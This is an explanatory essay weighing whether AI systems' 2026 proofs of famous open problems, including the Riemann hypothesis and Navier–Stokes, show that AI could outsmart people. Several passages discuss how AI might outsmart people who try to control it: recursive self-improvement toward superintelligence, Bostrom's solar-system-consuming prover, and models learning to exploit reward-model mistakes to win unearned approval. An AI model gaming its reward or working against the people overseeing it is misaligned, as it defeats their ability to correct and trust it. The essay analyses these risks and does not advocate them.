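# Is solving open mathematical problems evidence that an AI system can outsmart humans?

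## What is being asked

During 2026, artificial intelligence systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two of them were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The systems were large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some ran in large groups with little human help, and others worked with a mathematician. Few people deny that this is a major achievement, but there is disagreement about what it shows beyond mathematics, especially about whether it is a sign that AI systems could outsmart people who were trying to stop them.

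Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, just enough for a gold medal. On January 4, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved a version of one of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion, and on October 6 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented hundreds of further results. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's model Claude.

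Interpretations of these events differ widely. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. Yudkowsky said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Frank (2026), writing after the October release in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, accepted that it demonstrated the technology's power but questioned the accompanying talk of imminent superintelligence. Frank pointed out that people had given the machines both the problems and the record of earlier work on them.

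### Three claims

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because people switch between three claims. One is that AI systems are better than people at proving theorems. A broader claim is that they have general intelligence, meaning the ability to do well across most kinds of mental work, including unfamiliar kinds. The third, which worries people most, is that AI systems can outsmart us, meaning they can get their way against capable people who want a different outcome and can respond.

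Buying a used car is enough to pull the three apart. Anna does sums faster than anyone in her town. On the dealer's forecourt she works out the true cost of a five-year loan in her head, and then she misreads the service history and takes the oil under the engine for rainwater. Her friend Ruth is good at nearly everything she turns to. Ruth learns the market in an evening, spots the leak and understands the contract. She still pays about what the dealer hoped to get, because he knows what the car cost him and how long it has stood there, he has made this sale a thousand times, and whenever she changes her approach he changes his. So Anna's skill with numbers did not bring general ability with it, and Ruth's general ability did not win her the negotiation. (The dealer, for his part, may be hopeless at algebra.)

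The claim about theorems has the most direct support of the three. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), Pagel starts from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and counts about three famous problems solved a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. One of the thirteen is a candidate theory of quantum gravity rather than a theorem. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Yates expects people to look back on November as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

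Proving theorems is only part of what mathematicians do. Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026) that AI systems were resolving major open questions autonomously but arguably still trailed people at building theories, asking questions and explaining. He did not expect the gap to last and advised the profession not to base its plans on it. While the gap lasts, "better at proving theorems" is a narrower claim than "better at mathematics", let alone "better at thinking".

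General intelligence is harder to define. In *Why aren't smart people happier?* (2022), Mastroianni describes a definition that many psychologists can accept, under which it is "a very general mental capability" and expressly distinct from narrow academic skill. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed in Arnold's *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), argues that the idea of intelligence is itself problematic and that AI makers tend to think of it narrowly. If he is right, there may be no good answer to whether a system "has" general intelligence. We can still ask whether a system would get its way in a particular contest without first settling what intelligence is. The answer will depend on the contest, since Ruth might have done very well against a dealer in his first week.

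### Open problems, proofs and Lean

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has publicly answered. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Erdős, which by September 2026 held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch AI warns that many of these problems attracted little attention and turned out to be easy once somebody made a modest effort, while others are central to whole subfields. A report that an AI has solved an open problem can therefore describe a minor result or a major one.

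The words "in public" also matter. OpenAI researchers once announced that a model had found the solution to an Erdős problem, when it had found an existing solution in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. By contrast, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that the model behind the January 2026 proof had solved that problem "more or less autonomously", after some initial feedback.

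A proof starts from statements mathematicians already accept and reaches a new one by steps that each follow from what came before. For example, we can prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. An odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so we can write any two odd numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* + 2, or 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. This argument covers every pair of odd numbers, which checking examples could never do. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out, was still unproved after mathematicians had confirmed it by computer in the first 12 trillion relevant cases, Pagel notes. Disproving a general claim can take much less, since a single counterexample is enough.

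De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe the proofs that mathematicians write for each other as full of gaps and tacit assumptions, often with small mistakes that other experts can repair. A formal proof spells out every step and assumption so that a computer program can check it. In the example about odd numbers, a formal proof would state exactly what "odd" means and which rule of arithmetic allows one to take the 2 outside the bracket.

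Most of the formal proofs of 2026 are in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. A person or an AI system types in the statement, with every term defined, and then the steps of the proof, and Lean either accepts the whole or rejects it. Authors can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already in Lean. If it lacks something they need, they have to add it themselves, which can be a huge job. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in May 2026, the ordinary proof ran to 18 pages and the Lean version to 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI explains that this was mainly because the ordinary proof could cite a deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet contain.

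Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. It would also accept a proof of a subtly different statement, so people must still compare the formal statement with the intended one, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. People had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis, since Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had put a formal statement of it into Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. The checker might also contain a bug, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, on the same proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). After checks like these, there is very little room to doubt that the answer is right, and the remaining debate is about what it shows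 about the system that found it.

### Learning from checked answers

Checking also helps explain how the systems became so good. Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a huge amount of writing and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model assigns a high probability to the word that comes next. They then use reinforcement learning, which Alex Wei of OpenAI's Olympiad team described to Scientific American as rewarding good behavior and penalizing bad.

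In mathematics, the training works roughly like this. The developers give the model a problem, have it write out many attempts, and check each one. Then they adjust the model's internal numbers to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely and the kind that led to wrong answers less likely. If 3 in 100 attempts succeed at first, perhaps 10 will after the adjustment, which gives the developers more successes to reward in the next round. They repeat the process over a great many problems. This requires problems that the model solves at least occasionally and a dependable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the developers don't need to know how to solve the problems themselves.

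A verifiable domain is a field that meets the first of those needs, where one can check a proposed answer reliably and with little effort, and so train and test a model at scale. Wei contrasted such fields with poetry, where readers disagree about what is good. Problems with a single numerical answer are the easiest to check. Written proofs are harder, and three former Olympiad medalists had to grade the ones from OpenAI's model by hand, but a computer can check a proof once it is in Lean. Much of programming is also verifiable, since one can run the code and see whether it works.

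Yudkowsky argues, as Mowshowitz quotes him, that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This can include tasks with an opponent, such as chess, where the rules settle who won. It doesn't include persuading a hostile committee, because there is no answer key, each committee can be approached for the first time only once, and its members may hide their reasons for voting as they did. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much of outsmarting people can be definitely tested.

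### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the observation if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the observation if the claim is false)

Suppose you wonder whether the family next door has gone on holiday. You notice three things about their house and roughly estimate how often you would see each.

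| Observation | If they are away | If they are not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is gone | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Four days of newspapers lie on the step | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| The curtains are closed at midnight | 95% | 95% | 1 |

The missing car is weak evidence because the family often drives to work or to the shops. The newspapers are strong evidence. The closed curtains are no evidence, even though we would expect them if the family were on holiday. A ratio below 1 would count against the claim.

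Whether something is evidence is thus a different question from whether it is strong evidence. The first question is fairly easy to answer for the results of 2026. If the best AI systems still could not manage school algebra at the end of the year, nearly everyone would take that as a reason to doubt that they could outsmart capable people. But if failure would have lowered the probability of the claim, success has to raise it. So the results are evidence that AI systems can outsmart people. Somebody who says they have no bearing is probably overstating a better point, that the evidence might be weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 rather than 50.

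People disagree about that ratio, and mostly about its denominator, which is the probability of these results if the systems *cannot* outsmart people. Someone who thinks the systems are superb at proving theorems but at little else will say the results were quite probable even so, because mathematical work can be verified and people supplied the problems and a long record of earlier work. Others think the same methods would produce skill at almost anything, and they will find it hard to imagine a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be easy for people to control.

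The evidence should include failed attempts as well as successes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdos problem* reports that in January 2026 a database of attempts on Erdős problems showed AI succeeding only one or two percent of the time, mostly on the easier ones. Tao warned that failures rarely get published while successes go viral. Stronger models have since exceeded that success rate, but selective reporting remains a problem. "AI solved a famous problem" is weaker evidence if AI tried hundreds of famous problems and only the successes made the news. Yudkowsky replies that this worry does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, since people had singled it out beforehand.

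Surprise does not make evidence strong either. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until about 2035, so the result was improbable by their estimates. But it could have been equally improbable whether or not AI systems can outsmart people, in which case the likelihood ratio would be 1. The forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress in mathematics, and it takes a further argument to conclude from this that AI systems can outsmart people.

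## The case that it is strong evidence

People who see the results of 2026 as strong evidence make two different arguments. The first is that a system that out-thought the best mathematicians on the problems they cared about most can probably out-think people in other areas too. The second is that the theorems are a preview of what AI will soon do to AI research, and that this research will produce systems that can outsmart people. The second argument does not assume that today's systems can outsmart people outside mathematics.

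### Out-thinking the best mathematicians

The direct argument is that people had already tried hard to solve these problems. Erdős's conjecture about distances was nearly 80 years old when OpenAI's model disproved it in May. In remarks that OpenAI (2026) published with the result, Noga Alon of Princeton thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, along with many in other fields. Unlike an exam, which compares a system only with the people who sat it, a famous open problem compares the system with everyone who ever tried to solve it, with no time limit.

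Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, since each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair belongs to two points. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five gives more, because points that were five units apart are then one unit apart. Each point away from the edge has twelve such partners, four of them five steps along an axis and eight of them three steps one way and four the other, which makes about 6*n* pairs.

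Some distances occur in even more directions. We can find them by factorising in the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this kind of construction, in which the number of pairs grows like *n* to a power that falls towards 1 as *n* increases. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and these gave at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin, also of Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

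Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the ingredients well but were surprised that they were relevant to a problem about dots in a plane. So the model had connected two distant subjects, against prevailing expert opinion, and had made a long argument without fatal errors. The number theorist Arul Shankar concluded that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition".

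OpenAI also argued that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant areas of knowledge and produce work that survives expert scrutiny has abilities that are useful in biology, engineering, medicine and especially AI research. None of those fields involves an opponent, but a burglar or a fraud investigator also has to plan many steps ahead, notice mistakes early and put together facts that nobody else has connected. If these abilities are general, a model should be able to use them to outsmart people as well.

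Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis a canary. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that in *Superintelligence* (2014) Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Yudkowsky also compared the November announcement to a private company reporting that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is well short of weapons grade, but most of the enrichment work needed to get there is already done.

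In March, Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a proof to need "a new type of mathematics", or a link between areas that nobody had joined before. If they are right, whatever proved the hypothesis must have done more than apply known methods very fast.

It is too early to say whether it did. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams reports that it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. A person may also have solved the problem at about the same time. Months before the announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which other mathematicians are still working through. If his proof is correct, this problem is a poor example of AI succeeding where everyone else had failed.

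### Which results came from general-purpose models

A chess program can beat every grandmaster and be useless at everything else, so people generally don't take its wins as a sign that it could outsmart humans in general. The same may be true of a system built only to prove theorems. Solving open problems is therefore much stronger direct evidence if the proofs came from models that also write emails and debug software.

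OpenAI said the May proof came from "a new general-purpose reasoning model". According to the company, nobody had trained the model specifically for mathematics, built a proof-search procedure around it, or aimed it at this problem. The problem was one of a collection of Erdős problems in an evaluation of the model.

The August results, presented in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), are almost as clear. OpenAI credited them to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model", and priced the tokens needed to find all the solutions at roughly $2,000, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) Astra went on general release in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

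The evidence that a general-purpose model produced the Navier–Stokes proof is less direct. OpenAI described an internal model, still in training, that was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and had done unusually well on benchmarks "including mathematics", which implies that it also did well in other subjects. The company did not call the model general-purpose. It also ran about 10,000 copies at once and steered them, so the success was partly due to this setup.

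OpenAI credited the October results to the same model, which it said it was working to release. Most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average cost of a result very roughly between $100 and $1,000, far too little for a run with 10,000 agents. So the model could solve serious problems without a huge organisation of agents around it.

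The Riemann proof came from Claude, a general assistant, but the mathematician Alpöge worked with it throughout. He describes guiding the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

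For these reasons, a chess program is a poor comparison. A milder worry remains. People can use a general-purpose model for many tasks, but its developers may still have trained it far more on mathematics than on anything else, and its abilities could be correspondingly uneven.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create the first reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer), thinks that at least the method is general. He told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that on "basically any reasoning benchmark" models do better the longer they think. Nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so developers run many agents in parallel, which is less efficient but faster. Patel estimated that the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes were equal to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. If Brown is right, a developer could put the same effort into other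 hard questions and expect some progress, though he cautioned that the science of running agents at that scale is not yet very good. Benchmarks also come with a way of scoring answers, so better scores on them don't show how much extra thinking time would help in a negotiation.

Daniel Litt starts from the premise that AI systems "robustly superhuman" at most or all of mathematics will arrive soon, and asks what universities, journals and students should do about it. He adds that theorems were always a stand-in for what mathematicians wanted, since a computer could derive consequences of the axioms forever without anyone understanding more. One can therefore accept everything the direct route assumes about mathematics without drawing any conclusion about whether AI can outsmart people.

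### The detour through AI research

Patel (2026) gives the fullest version of the indirect route in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

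The argument has five steps, and mathematics supplies the main evidence for only one of them.

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| AI systems have become extremely good at well-scoped problems, which have a clear statement and a clear test of success | Mathematics |
| AI research rewards solving such problems even more than mathematics does | The history of machine learning |
| AI systems will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers | The steps above, and reports from inside AI companies |
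| Automated research will squeeze years of progress into one | Extrapolation from past models |
| The progress will be general, and so will reach every field | How earlier inventions spread from task to task |

For the opening step Patel points to the speed of the change. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He grants that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics where checking is easy, such as finding counterexamples. (To the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions, he replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.)

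He may be conceding too much about counterexamples. Leech and colleagues found that they made up only 78 (21%) of the 372 problems in the October release, and that most of the results were general proofs. The same analysis shows that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten. That hardly weakens this step of the argument, because a mathematician who settled one in ten of the long-standing problems they tried would be extraordinary.

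Patel argues that mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory mattered far more than knowing exactly how many pairs of *n* dots can be one unit apart. AI companies want a recipe that trains a better model, and they care little about theory for its own sake. A machine that grinds through random conjectures is therefore of limited use to mathematics, but one that tries one plausible training recipe after another would be worth a fortune to an AI company.

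Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Many earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to follow the one before, and information from the start of a long passage tended to fade. Researchers had already added attention to these networks, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on whichever other words matter for the one it is processing. The transformer dropped word-by-word processing and relied on attention, so chips could process all the words of a training text at once.

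Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, has a half-finished essay on how somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had by then identified attention as a way to train in parallel and carry information across longer texts. On this account, the field lacked somebody persistent enough to put known pieces together and test the result. The model did something very similar with unit distances in May.

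The example is a good one, but it looks stronger in hindsight because we know which combination worked. A system searching in 2015 would have faced a great many others that looked about as promising, and it would have had to train a network to test each one. Persistence is less of an advantage in AI research than in mathematics, because a failed attempt can use a lot of computer time, while a wrong turn in a proof only requires more thinking.

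Patel offers more than the analogy to support the claim that AI will match the best researchers. Douglas had told Patel (2025) that reinforcement learning could now bring language models to expert level "given the right feedback loop", though he thought this had been conclusively shown only in competitive programming and mathematics. The essay also cites reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the independent evaluator METR that AI is already speeding up AI research.

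The next step is harder to support because nobody has seen it happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, treats it as close to automatic, because a system that can take over AI research can build better AIs, and soon one that beats people at everything. But he puts the chance of a system that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worries that some people are overreacting. Other well-informed people disagree more widely about the odds. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

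Patel's conclusion is about expertise, so it takes one more step to get to outsmarting. The step looks short, since negotiators, generals and confidence tricksters are all experts in something. (Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, goes further in an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, and argues that people might have very little chance against even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.)

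Mathematical results are evidence mainly for the first step of the argument, so they can raise the probability of the conclusion only so far. Suppose that a year ago someone gave the first step a 50% chance, and gave the remaining steps together a 40% chance if the first held. The conclusion then had a 20% chance. Even if the theorems make the first step certain, that rises only to 40%, and any further increase has to come from learning more about AI research.

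### The objections Patel took up

Patel answered some of his critics on November 24 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). (Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A reader named Jim said he used AI every day in his job and saw nothing of the kind, and he asked whether Patel had a real job where he did the same. Patel mostly agreed about the present, saying that AI systems are "currently worse than humans at almost everything" and that a model can solve Millennium Prize problems and still be no use as his video editor. But he claimed that AI research is one of the few narrow areas where they will excel, and that excelling there improves everything else. He imagines a single year with as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

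This reply defends the indirect argument but gives up the direct one, that proving theorems already shows a general ability to out-think people. Anyone who makes the direct argument has to explain the video editing example. Patel doesn't, because he expects the general ability to come later and from a different source. He and Yudkowsky are therefore supporting different claims.

Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a score before anybody can improve it, and that with a bad definition, the system can raise the number without getting better at what the number was meant to track. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that are hard to game in this way, and finding the data to go with them. In her view, Patel took the hard part for granted by saying that AI would automate the data as well.

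Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is a precise test of the first stage of training. They could also time how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, count the open mathematical problems it solves, or see whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements in learning methods also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to beat the best translation systems, and it turned out to be good at generating images. They debugged reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other purposes.

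On data, Patel cited a study he funded, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text more cleverly and generating artificial text. Patel argued that researchers can do this without being experts in anything but machine learning. This reasonably answers half of Wu's objection, but it makes the transformer, a new design, look less typical of recent AI progress. All the measures Patel lists also belong to verifiable domains, so his case for abilities such as persuasion depends entirely on improvements spreading from those domains.

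### What would have to be false

The direct route fails if the mathematicians' long failure had causes other than the limits of human thought. Perhaps the pieces of a solution lay in fields whose experts seldom talk to each other, and the problem called for wider reading and more patience than any one person has. A system with those advantages would not necessarily be good at handling an opponent. The route also fails if planning and error-correction work well in a proof only because every step can be checked. A system might then do worse in a negotiation, where it could go wrong for an hour without any sign of it.

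The indirect route can hold despite both of those. But it fails if the important problems in AI research are the ones nobody knows how to score, if progress depends more on computing power for experiments than on ideas to test, or if better learning methods keep producing lopsided systems that improve mainly at what their developers can measure. Ruth understood the car, the market and the contract, but she didn't know what the dealer had paid. Similarly, even AI that beat the best experts in every field might not get its way if people kept control of things that expertise cannot supply.

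## The case that it is weak evidence

People who see the results as weak evidence can accept that the proofs are correct and that good mathematicians had tried and failed to find them. They think AI systems would probably have solved these problems in 2026 even if the systems were very bad at getting their way against capable people. There are four main arguments for this view, and all of them have serious replies.

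### Mathematics has an answer key

The most familiar argument starts from how developers train the models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for reinforcement learning in verifiable domains. In simplified form, developers adjust the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of verify(answer) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The function "verify" gives 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The second term discourages training from moving the model too far from its starting version, and β sets how strongly. The formula isn't specific to mathematics. A developer could use it to train a model to negotiate with hostage-takers, given a program that could immediately and correctly check whether the model's next sentence was the right thing to say. Nobody knows how to write that program, whereas developers can already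 use Lean to check proofs.

Adam Kucharski wrote *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* a couple of weeks after the unit-distance result, when several startups were working on checkable proofs in the belief that a machine that mastered mathematical reasoning could master intelligence. He compares this belief to the hopes Enlightenment thinkers had for the law. The Prussian Code, which took effect in 1794, had more than 17,000 articles and was meant to cover every possible legal situation. But it left technical terms undefined, and cases kept coming up that the articles did not settle. Judges could not appeal to earlier decisions, so they relied on their own interpretation. In France, Voltaire complained about courts that added up fractions of proofs, so that eight pieces of hearsay, all repeating one baseless rumour, made a full proof.

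Kucharski concludes that many important decisions have no provably right answer. He thinks this is true even of some programming, since code can run perfectly and still rest on unacceptable assumptions.

Most of his examples are about what is fair or worth wanting, but someone can outsmart people without knowing either. A swindler doesn't need a theory of justice, and he can tell whether a swindle worked by checking his bank balance. The argument is stronger if it is about how much practice is possible. A model can get more feedback from a few minutes of algebra than a campaign manager gets from forty years of elections. A manager who runs one election every two years sees only twenty results in that time. Each result also depends on the economy, the candidate and the other side's mistakes, and nobody can rerun the election with a different slogan.

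Developers can also train models without an answer key. They can ask people to compare answers, train a second model (a reward model) to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores in place of the checker's. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), fairly small language models improved at open-ended tasks when a reward model scored them, whereas the gains from a checker levelled off. Reward models make mistakes, which the model in training can learn to exploit. This is usually just a nuisance, but it is more worrying here because winning unearned approval is a large part of swindling people.

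Mathematical results are easy to check, which is a good explanation of why AI became good at mathematics early. It also makes the theorems weaker evidence about negotiation or politics. But it is a poor reason to expect those abilities to lag far behind for long, especially if Patel is right that AI research is full of problems with clear scores.

### What people expected from chess

People have drawn, or been prepared to draw, too much from a machine's success before. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) described how a computer might play a decent game. People generally thought that skilful chess required thinking, so he argued that a machine that played well would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow our concept of thinking. He also hoped that work on chess would help solve more important problems, including translation,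 orchestrating a melody and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter went further and guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Not everyone had shared Hofstadter's belief. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that, as far as he could remember, the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

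Deep Blue's method was close to the simpler of the two that Shannon had described. The program gives each position a score. In Shannon's example, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for things like weak pawns, and the opponent's total is subtracted. The program then chooses the move that leaves it with the highest score, assuming the opponent always makes the best reply. If White has three possible moves, and the scores after Black's best replies are +1, −7 and −6, White plays the first.

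No computer can look ahead to the end of a chess game. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, which gives roughly 10^120 possible games. Looking only six steps ahead gives about 30^6, or 729 million, positions. According to a profile of Hofstadter quoted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), Deep Blue looked at least that far ahead and could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second. At that rate, it could evaluate all 729 million in a little over two seconds, while Kasparov could consider only a few dozen.

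Deep Blue played chess like a grandmaster without having whatever grandmasters have, though people had reasoned that a machine would need it. It could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter later said, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" (quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*). *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, March 2026) described chess as a test of intelligence that people had largely abandoned once engines could pass it "mindlessly". Deep Blue also beat an opponent who was doing his best to win, which a system does not do when it proves theorems.

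Mathematics has a more recent precedent. Around 2023, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown math videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply have general intelligence. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be just one more benchmark. In their 2026 conversation, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel called that answer "very wise and correct". Sanderson explained that contestants can train for much of the Olympiad, and that by 2024 a program could solve the geometry problem in nineteen seconds by brute force.

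The comparison has an obvious weakness, because IBM built Deep Blue for one game, while the recent systems are mostly general-purpose models. Kucharski mentions an amateur who solved an Erdős problem using only a GPT-5.4 Pro subscription. In this respect, today's models are much closer than Deep Blue to what Hofstadter predicted, since the same program that proves a theorem can also talk about poetry.

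People already knew that the models had wide abilities before they solved any famous problem. The theorems are new evidence about only one ability, which might still rest on a shortcut. Deep Blue's shortcut was to examine hundreds of millions of positions. For proofs, the most likely shortcut is to read everything and keep trying. Tao said that the people who had looked at the amateur's problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", so solving it may have required only a different start rather than deeper thought.

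But this shortcut would be more worrying than Deep Blue's. A plan that everyone has overlooked for the same reason would be especially useful against an opponent, and wide reading and patience help in almost any contest. The chess precedent is a good reason not to infer a general mind from a single feat, but a weaker reason to dismiss a feat by a system that can already do many other things.

### Choosing the questions

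Proving theorems is also only part of mathematics, as Litt pointed out. Toby Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026) describes how machines have taken over one mathematical activity after another. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which calculators and computers now do. Over the last 40 years, programs such as Mathematica have largely taken over algebraic manipulation, and machines are now taking over proof. Ord thinks that choosing which questions to ask is a deeper activity than proof, and that founding new fields is deeper still.

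Choosing questions is hard because there are so many of them. If a statement fits on a line of 80 characters, and each character is one of 50 symbols, there are 50^80 possible lines, or about 10^136. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^122 years to finish. Most of the lines are gibberish, but even if we kept only one in a trillion trillion, the machine would still need about 10^98 years. Ord remarks that even a machine this fast would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burnt out. Human mathematicians somehow find good questions without looking at most of the bad ones.

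Ord also measures the contribution of a question in bits, where one bit records a single yes-or-no choice. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, whoever first asked whether it was true supplied 199 of them, and the proof adds the last. This shows how much a good question contains, but it doesn't measure how hard the last bit is to find. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and finding the missing bit took 167 years.

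Ord's examples of new fields include probability theory in the 17th century and the geometry of higher dimensions, curved spaces and fractals in the 19th. He thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of the new geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing figures in the sand. Yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

Sanderson's favourite example shows why this would be difficult to train for. By the 18th century, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to degree four and wanted one for degree five. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the answer had something to do with symmetry. The expression (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) takes only three values however its letters are shuffled, which is related to the fact that an equation of degree four can be reduced to one of degree three. The same approach to degree five needs an expression in five letters that takes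 only three or four values over all 120 orderings, and no such expression exists. Niels Henrik Abel later proved that there is no general formula. Évariste Galois, still a teenager, developed Lagrange's idea about symmetry into the beginnings of group theory, and the academy in Paris rejected his papers.

Sanderson says mathematicians took about a hundred years to agree that the idea was good. An AI developer can't wait that long to find out whether to reward a model for an idea. This gap in training could also matter in a contest with people, because an opponent doesn't supply a well-posed problem. When Ruth was bargaining for the car, for example, nobody told her that the useful question was how long it had been on the forecourt.

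Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This is a good answer to anyone who finds Ord's essay comforting, because if a system can do that much without important abilities, we can't assume it needs them to do other things that would alarm us.

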